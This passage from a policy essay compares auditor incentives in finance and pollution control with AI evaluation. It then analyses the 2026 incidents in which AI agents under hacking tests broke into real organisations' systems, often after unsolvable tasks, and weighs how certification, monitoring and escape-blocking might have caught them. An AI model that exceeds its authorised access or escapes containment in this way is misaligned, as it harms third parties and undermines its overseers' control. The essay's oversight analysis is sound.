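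EY's senior people then behaved badly too. On the day of the message, the SEC asked the firm about complaints of cheating, and an employee reported that a colleague had emailed answers to an ethics exam. EY replied to the SEC the next day without mentioning the report, giving the impression that it had no current problem. Senior lawyers at EY knew about the report by the following day, and members of senior management discussed the investigation in October, but the firm didn't correct its reply. It decided to tell the PCAOB only once it had "a credible plan in place to address the problem". The SEC found out in March 2020, when the PCAOB passed on what EY had told it.

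EY admitted these facts. The SEC credited it with thoroughly investigating the cheating itself and disciplining staff, some of whom it dismissed. The settlement's other requirements included hiring two outside consultants, one to review the firm's ethics policies and the other to examine its failure to correct the misleading reply (SEC, *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating*, 2022).

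The case shows how much a personal credential can depend on the holder's employer, though not that any of EY's audits were wrong or that most of its accountants cheated. EY set its accountants' workload, ran the software on which many of them took their tests, and decided how hard to look for cheating. A state board might see only that an accountant had completed a course. The AI audit credentials that require yearly training could have the same weakness if a holder's employer provides the courses and marks the tests.

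The fine also put pressure on the firm, which disciplining individuals could not have done. A licensing board could have punished 49 people without reaching the managers who had failed to add controls or the lawyers who left the reply uncorrected. A regulator of AI auditors would likewise need power over both the firm and whoever signs the report.

### When the developer pays the AI auditor

AI developers usually hire and pay the firms that test them, and California's SB 813 allows this for designated auditors. There is a reasonable case for this arrangement.

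Speed is probably the best argument for letting developers choose their own evaluators. A developer that plans to release a model in three weeks can call an evaluator that already knows its systems. A public body would first have to choose someone, agree a contract and arrange secure access. By the time it had finished, the developer might have changed the model.

Auditors of AI developers also need to see unreleased models and internal records, and a developer may show more to auditors it has chosen and trusts with its secrets. Learning how a company works takes time too. Duflo and colleagues accept that assigning auditors for more than a year may be better in complicated settings such as financial auditing, where a new auditor has to learn the client's books.

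Having developers pay for evaluations also spares taxpayers the cost, and frontier developers can afford thorough work. Part of the problem in Gujarat was that plants paid auditors less than an honest audit cost. A developer that pays its evaluator generously at least avoids that problem.

Supporters can also argue that auditors have reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence of this even in Gujarat, where auditors known for accuracy could charge more. They think reputation may work better in markets with a few large firms, but say recent American history suggests it isn't enough without oversight.

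None of this removes the auditor's reason to please the client. An evaluator with four developers as clients loses about a quarter of its income if one leaves, and it may not find another to replace it. A developer can also get a favourable result without asking for a false one, by hiring a firm whose methods tend to find less or by giving the auditor a narrower job. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers usually grant access to confidential information through individually negotiated contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They want standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

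Gujarat's 2015 rules suggest a compromise in which the developer pays the auditor but doesn't choose it. For example, each frontier developer could pay a fixed fee, and an outside body could assign it an auditor from a list of qualified candidates for three years. The public would still pay little, and the auditor would have time to learn the developer's systems. Most of the delay would come at the start of each three-year period. Developers would lose the right to pick people they trust, so the contracts would need strict confidentiality rules.

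Random assignment would require enough qualified auditors to choose from. If only two firms can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and one of them already works for the developer as a consultant, assigning the auditor at random changes nothing. Certification could help by giving the outside body a list of competent candidates, a more modest job than proving that an audit is honest.

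Spot checks are also less likely to reach an auditor that does few audits. In Gujarat, if each plant had an independent 20 per cent chance of being checked, a team that falsified its reports at all 15 of its plants would have had about a 96 per cent chance of at least one check (1 − 0.8¹⁵). At the same rate, an AI auditor with three clients would have only a 49 per cent chance. Reaching 96 per cent would mean repeating about two-thirds of its audits. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could do this, but that many checks would require nearly as many skilled people as the audits do.

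AI tests are in one respect easier to repeat than pollution tests, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, with the same tools and safeguards, for a second evaluator to test later. Pollution varies from day to day, so two honest testers can get different results from the same chimney. Regulators would have to require developers to keep these copies, because developers change their systems often.

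But many of an AI auditor's conclusions are judgements, such as whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Two competent auditors may disagree, and the second isn't necessarily right. Gujarat's bonuses made sense because the second measurement was fairly reliable. If AI auditors earned more for agreeing with whoever repeated their work, they would have a reason to give the conventional answer and leave out unusual dangers that the other auditor might miss. It would be safer to pay such bonuses only for results that a second evaluator can reproduce, such as how often a model completes a particular attack.

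## The AI testing breaches of 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI models under test broke into the systems of organisations that had not agreed to take part. Testing whether a model can break into computers means letting it try, so a careless AI evaluator, unlike a careless pollution auditor, can directly cause the kind of harm they are checking for.

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed a break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI's own agents had broken in during an evaluation of their hacking ability. OpenAI realised this on 20 July and announced it the next day. In response, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its past test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that models had broken into three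 organisations during six of the runs.

All six runs involved a test environment built by Irregular, an Israeli contractor. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta had also broken into real systems during Irregular's tests. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July and Google at about the same time. Meta announced its case on 5 August. Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

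The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) also links Irregular to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI describes the evaluation that led to the breach as internal, so the newspaper may have confused the breach with OpenAI's other case.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave its agents internet access, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, though AISI has found no resulting harm.

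| Case | Who ran the test | Reported failure | How long it went unnoticed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic, with Irregular | The two firms misunderstood each other about internet access | About three months for the earliest breach | Automatic blocking of escape attempts, less internet access, rules for outside testers |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI | Early warnings didn't lead staff to stop the tests | Nine days, though staff had seen warning signs since late May | Faster alerts, an automatic pause, tighter isolation |
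| Meta | Irregular | Irregular left internet access on by mistake | Not public | Irregular disabled the test; Meta promised a full account |
| Google | Irregular | The same mistake | Two to three months | Irregular disabled the test |
| AISI | AISI | Nobody was monitoring the runs live, and some instructions were faulty | Up to three days | Restricted internet access, live monitoring, checks that tasks are solvable |

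### What went wrong

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular blames part of the problem on individual error. It says that its engineers gave a simulated company a name that matched a real website. They normally check such names, but this site was obscure and they missed it.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, found this explanation unsatisfactory. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, he points out that Irregular also implies that such overlaps are unavoidable, and that somebody might register a name after engineers have designed a test. Irregular's plan to keep rechecking names would directly address only these later registrations.

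OpenAI's case includes a decision that looks like an individual's mistake. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, and the staff on call let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But a month earlier, another team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand the significance of this. If the staff on call in June didn't know what that team had seen, better training might not have changed their decision. Barkett and colleagues call this kind of failure "structural secrecy", in which the ordinary division of labour keeps safety information from people who could act on it.

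The most common reported cause is faulty configuration. Irregular's environment had an internet connection that should have been off. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so the models mostly assumed that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. At AISI the connection was intentional, but faulty instructions in some runs led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task without exceeding its limits. In other runs agents exceeded the limits even with correct instructions, so the faulty instructions are only part of the explanation.

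Responsibility was also unclear. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and says it is approaching the repairs as if it were responsible. In *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, Griffin and Metz quote Meta's spokesperson as calling it "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with its customers, which suggests that the old process could leave the setup unclear.

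Weak monitoring let the breaches continue. Anthropic says that watching the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI had also reduced their usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says its production guardrails would have classified the Hugging Face activity as unsafe.

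Irregular argues that monitoring these tests is hard because the logs of a hacking test are full of attack activity, so ordinary tools flag almost everything. The difficulty is real, but Justin Elze, of the security company TrustedSec, told The Record that it seemed like a problem to solve before selling the service.

OpenAI has since introduced tools that alert staff within 30 minutes and pause the model if staff can't resolve the alert in that time, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic has built a system that stops a task when a model appears to be trying to escape. It also now blocks most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company is introducing new rules for third-party testers.

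Anthropic was late to notify the affected organisations mostly because it was late to discover the breaches. It told them, or tried to, three days after identifying the breaches. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Representative Casar, a member of Congress, complained that nothing in the company's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic found the breaches itself, but only after OpenAI's announcement gave it a reason to look.

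Google learned of its case in late July and made sure the three affected companies knew. It told the public only in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported the breaches, and said it hadn't thought disclosure was required because the model had caused no damage.

### Impossible tasks and missed misalignment

The difficulty of the tasks also contributed. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22 per cent) of the 898 tasks in the evaluation. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed during the breach. OpenAI thinks that agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and that some turned to riskier methods instead. AISI also suspects that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules.

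This doesn't make the task designer solely responsible, since a safe model should stop when it runs out of permitted options. In July, Anthropic described its breaches as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developer intends). It sounded less confident in a later assessment of the models' behaviour, writing that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic has added a test that gives the model a misconfigured hacking task with no permitted solution.

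### What certification might have caught

Nobody has tested whether certification would have prevented any of these breaches. The table below is an inference from what each kind of certificate examines.

| Reported cause | Personal credential | Accreditation of the evaluator | Audit of the developer's management system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual error | Possibly | Possibly, by requiring a second check | Unlikely |
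| Faulty configuration | Unlikely | Probably, if the assessor tries the connection | Possibly, if the tests are in scope |
| Unclear responsibility | No | Probably | Probably, if the tests are in scope |
| Weak monitoring | No | Possibly | Probably, if the tests are in scope |
| Late notification | No | Possibly | Unlikely |

The existing personal credentials mostly test the wrong skill for this purpose. OffSec and Hack The Box ask candidates to attack a simulated network that the issuer has already built and sealed off. Candidates don't have to show that they could build such a network and keep a model inside it. An issuer could also test this, along with the ability to recognise an unsolvable task. Even then, an evaluator with the credential could have assumed that the other company had closed the connection.

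Accreditation looks more useful, because the environment belonged to a contractor and several developers relied on it. CREST's code requires its members to record the scope of each test. A similar rule for AI evaluators could require the contractor and developer to record whether the environment has internet access and who checked. CREST's accreditation for AI-assisted penetration testing also requires firms to keep AI within authorised targets. It opened only on 28 July, too late for these tests.

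An accreditor might also ask how much time evaluators have. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations or more. It doesn't blame these deadlines for the breaches, but a team working that quickly has little time to confirm every assumption with its client.

Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs led to a breach, so an assessor who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finding one. An assessor who tried to load a web page from inside one of the affected environments would have discovered the fault in minutes, because the internet connection was presumably open every time a model used them, whether or not it attacked anyone.

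A management-system audit could have caught some of the failures inside the companies. An auditor checking OpenAI's monitoring under clause 9 of ISO/IEC 42001 in June might have noticed that one team's observations of unauthorised internet access hadn't reached the people responding to incidents. But the auditor would have had to be there at the right time, or to find an earlier example of the same weakness.

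AISI's case is harder. Allowing internet access had been common practice. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models but didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Barkett and colleagues call this false assurance from prior success, which means treating the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. An auditor who only checked that the right manager had approved the internet access would have passed AISI, but one who applied clause 8 strictly could have asked whether AISI had repeated its risk assessment since it began testing stronger models.

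None of these certificates would necessarily have made Google publish its case sooner. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent of the EU's duty to report serious incidents, so an auditor might not have objected to Google's silence if the company had followed its own procedure.

### Whether the certificates covered the tests

Anthropic's and Google's three-year ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would have been in force during the breaches unless a certification body had suspended them. OpenAI's compliance pages don't give a date for its certificate, but CEPA includes all three companies in a list of certificate holders that dates from July 2026 or later. Meta isn't on the list, though that doesn't prove it has no certificate.

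None of the three companies' public descriptions of their certificates mentions dangerous-capability testing, so outsiders can't tell whether any certificate covered the tests or whether an auditor had ever examined a hacking evaluation.

The certification bodies could respond with special audits, though they might not announce them publicly. Anthropic's July disclosure mentions neither the company's certificate nor Schellman, which issued it.

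METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, investigated OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, Fortune (2026) reports. That period excludes the warnings of late May and 27 June, the most relevant events for judging how OpenAI manages its tests. Anthropic and AISI also plan to have METR review their cases. Anthropic is also conducting its own in-depth analysis of both cases, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

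Irregular hasn't said how many incidents there were in total. When The Record examined Irregular's post in August, neither the company nor its customers had said publicly whether they had notified regulators. Neither Anthropic's disclosure nor Irregular's describes the qualifications of the people who set up the tests, so it is unclear whether any of them held a credential.

### Why the breaches can't show that certificates failed

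The breaches at three certified developers don't show whether ISO/IEC 42001 certificates predict safety, because nearly every developer in the comparison is certified. Suppose a researcher compares Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with Meta, assuming that Meta has no certificate. Even if Meta had the worst record of the four, chance alone would produce that result one time in four, so no ranking of these companies could meet the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance.

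The cases aren't independent either. All four developers had breaches in tests that involved Irregular, and Irregular says these came from one underlying issue. If four companies used the same faulty environment, their breaches are much weaker evidence about how each company is managed than separate mistakes would be.

Disclosure was also unequal. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes Google as having been one of the few AI labs that hadn't disclosed a security lapse. Anyone who counted public incidents in August would have found none for Google, although it already knew about three. A developer that never reviewed its old transcripts could still have no public incidents today.

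There is also no usable count of tests. Anthropic's six affected runs were about one in 23,500 of the runs it reviewed. At AISI, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, involved unauthorised action, which is about one in five. The same developer can therefore look extremely safe or rather dangerous, depending on who runs the test and whether it allows internet access. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but doesn't break this down by developer.

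Researchers could try to learn more from a small sample of companies by ranking them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades leading developers on their safety practices. If researchers had the number of breaches per test for five of those developers, they could check whether developers with better grades had lower breach rates.

Five developers can appear in 120 orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). If the grades are unrelated to breaches, each order is equally likely. One order matches the index perfectly, and four differ from it by a single swap of neighbours. The chance of getting one of these five is 5 ÷ 120, or about 4.2 per cent, which is just under the 5 per cent threshold for significance in a one-sided test (one that looks only for better grades going with fewer breaches). Another nine orders are two swaps away. Including them raises the chance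 to 14 ÷ 120, or 11.7 per cent, so a result two swaps from the index wouldn't be significant.

A real but moderate relationship would probably fail such a strict test. One late disclosure could also change the result. If the two rankings match perfectly, and the developer with the best grade then admits to enough old breaches to fall from first place to third, the rankings differ by two swaps. The result is then no longer significant, even though no developer's safety has changed.

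The researcher would also have to use grades from before the breaches became public. Otherwise the graders might have marked developers down for the breaches, and the index would appear to predict events the graders already knew about. Even if the earlier grades matched the breaches perfectly, that would be evidence about the index rather than about ISO/IEC 42001, because a certificate doesn't rank its holders.
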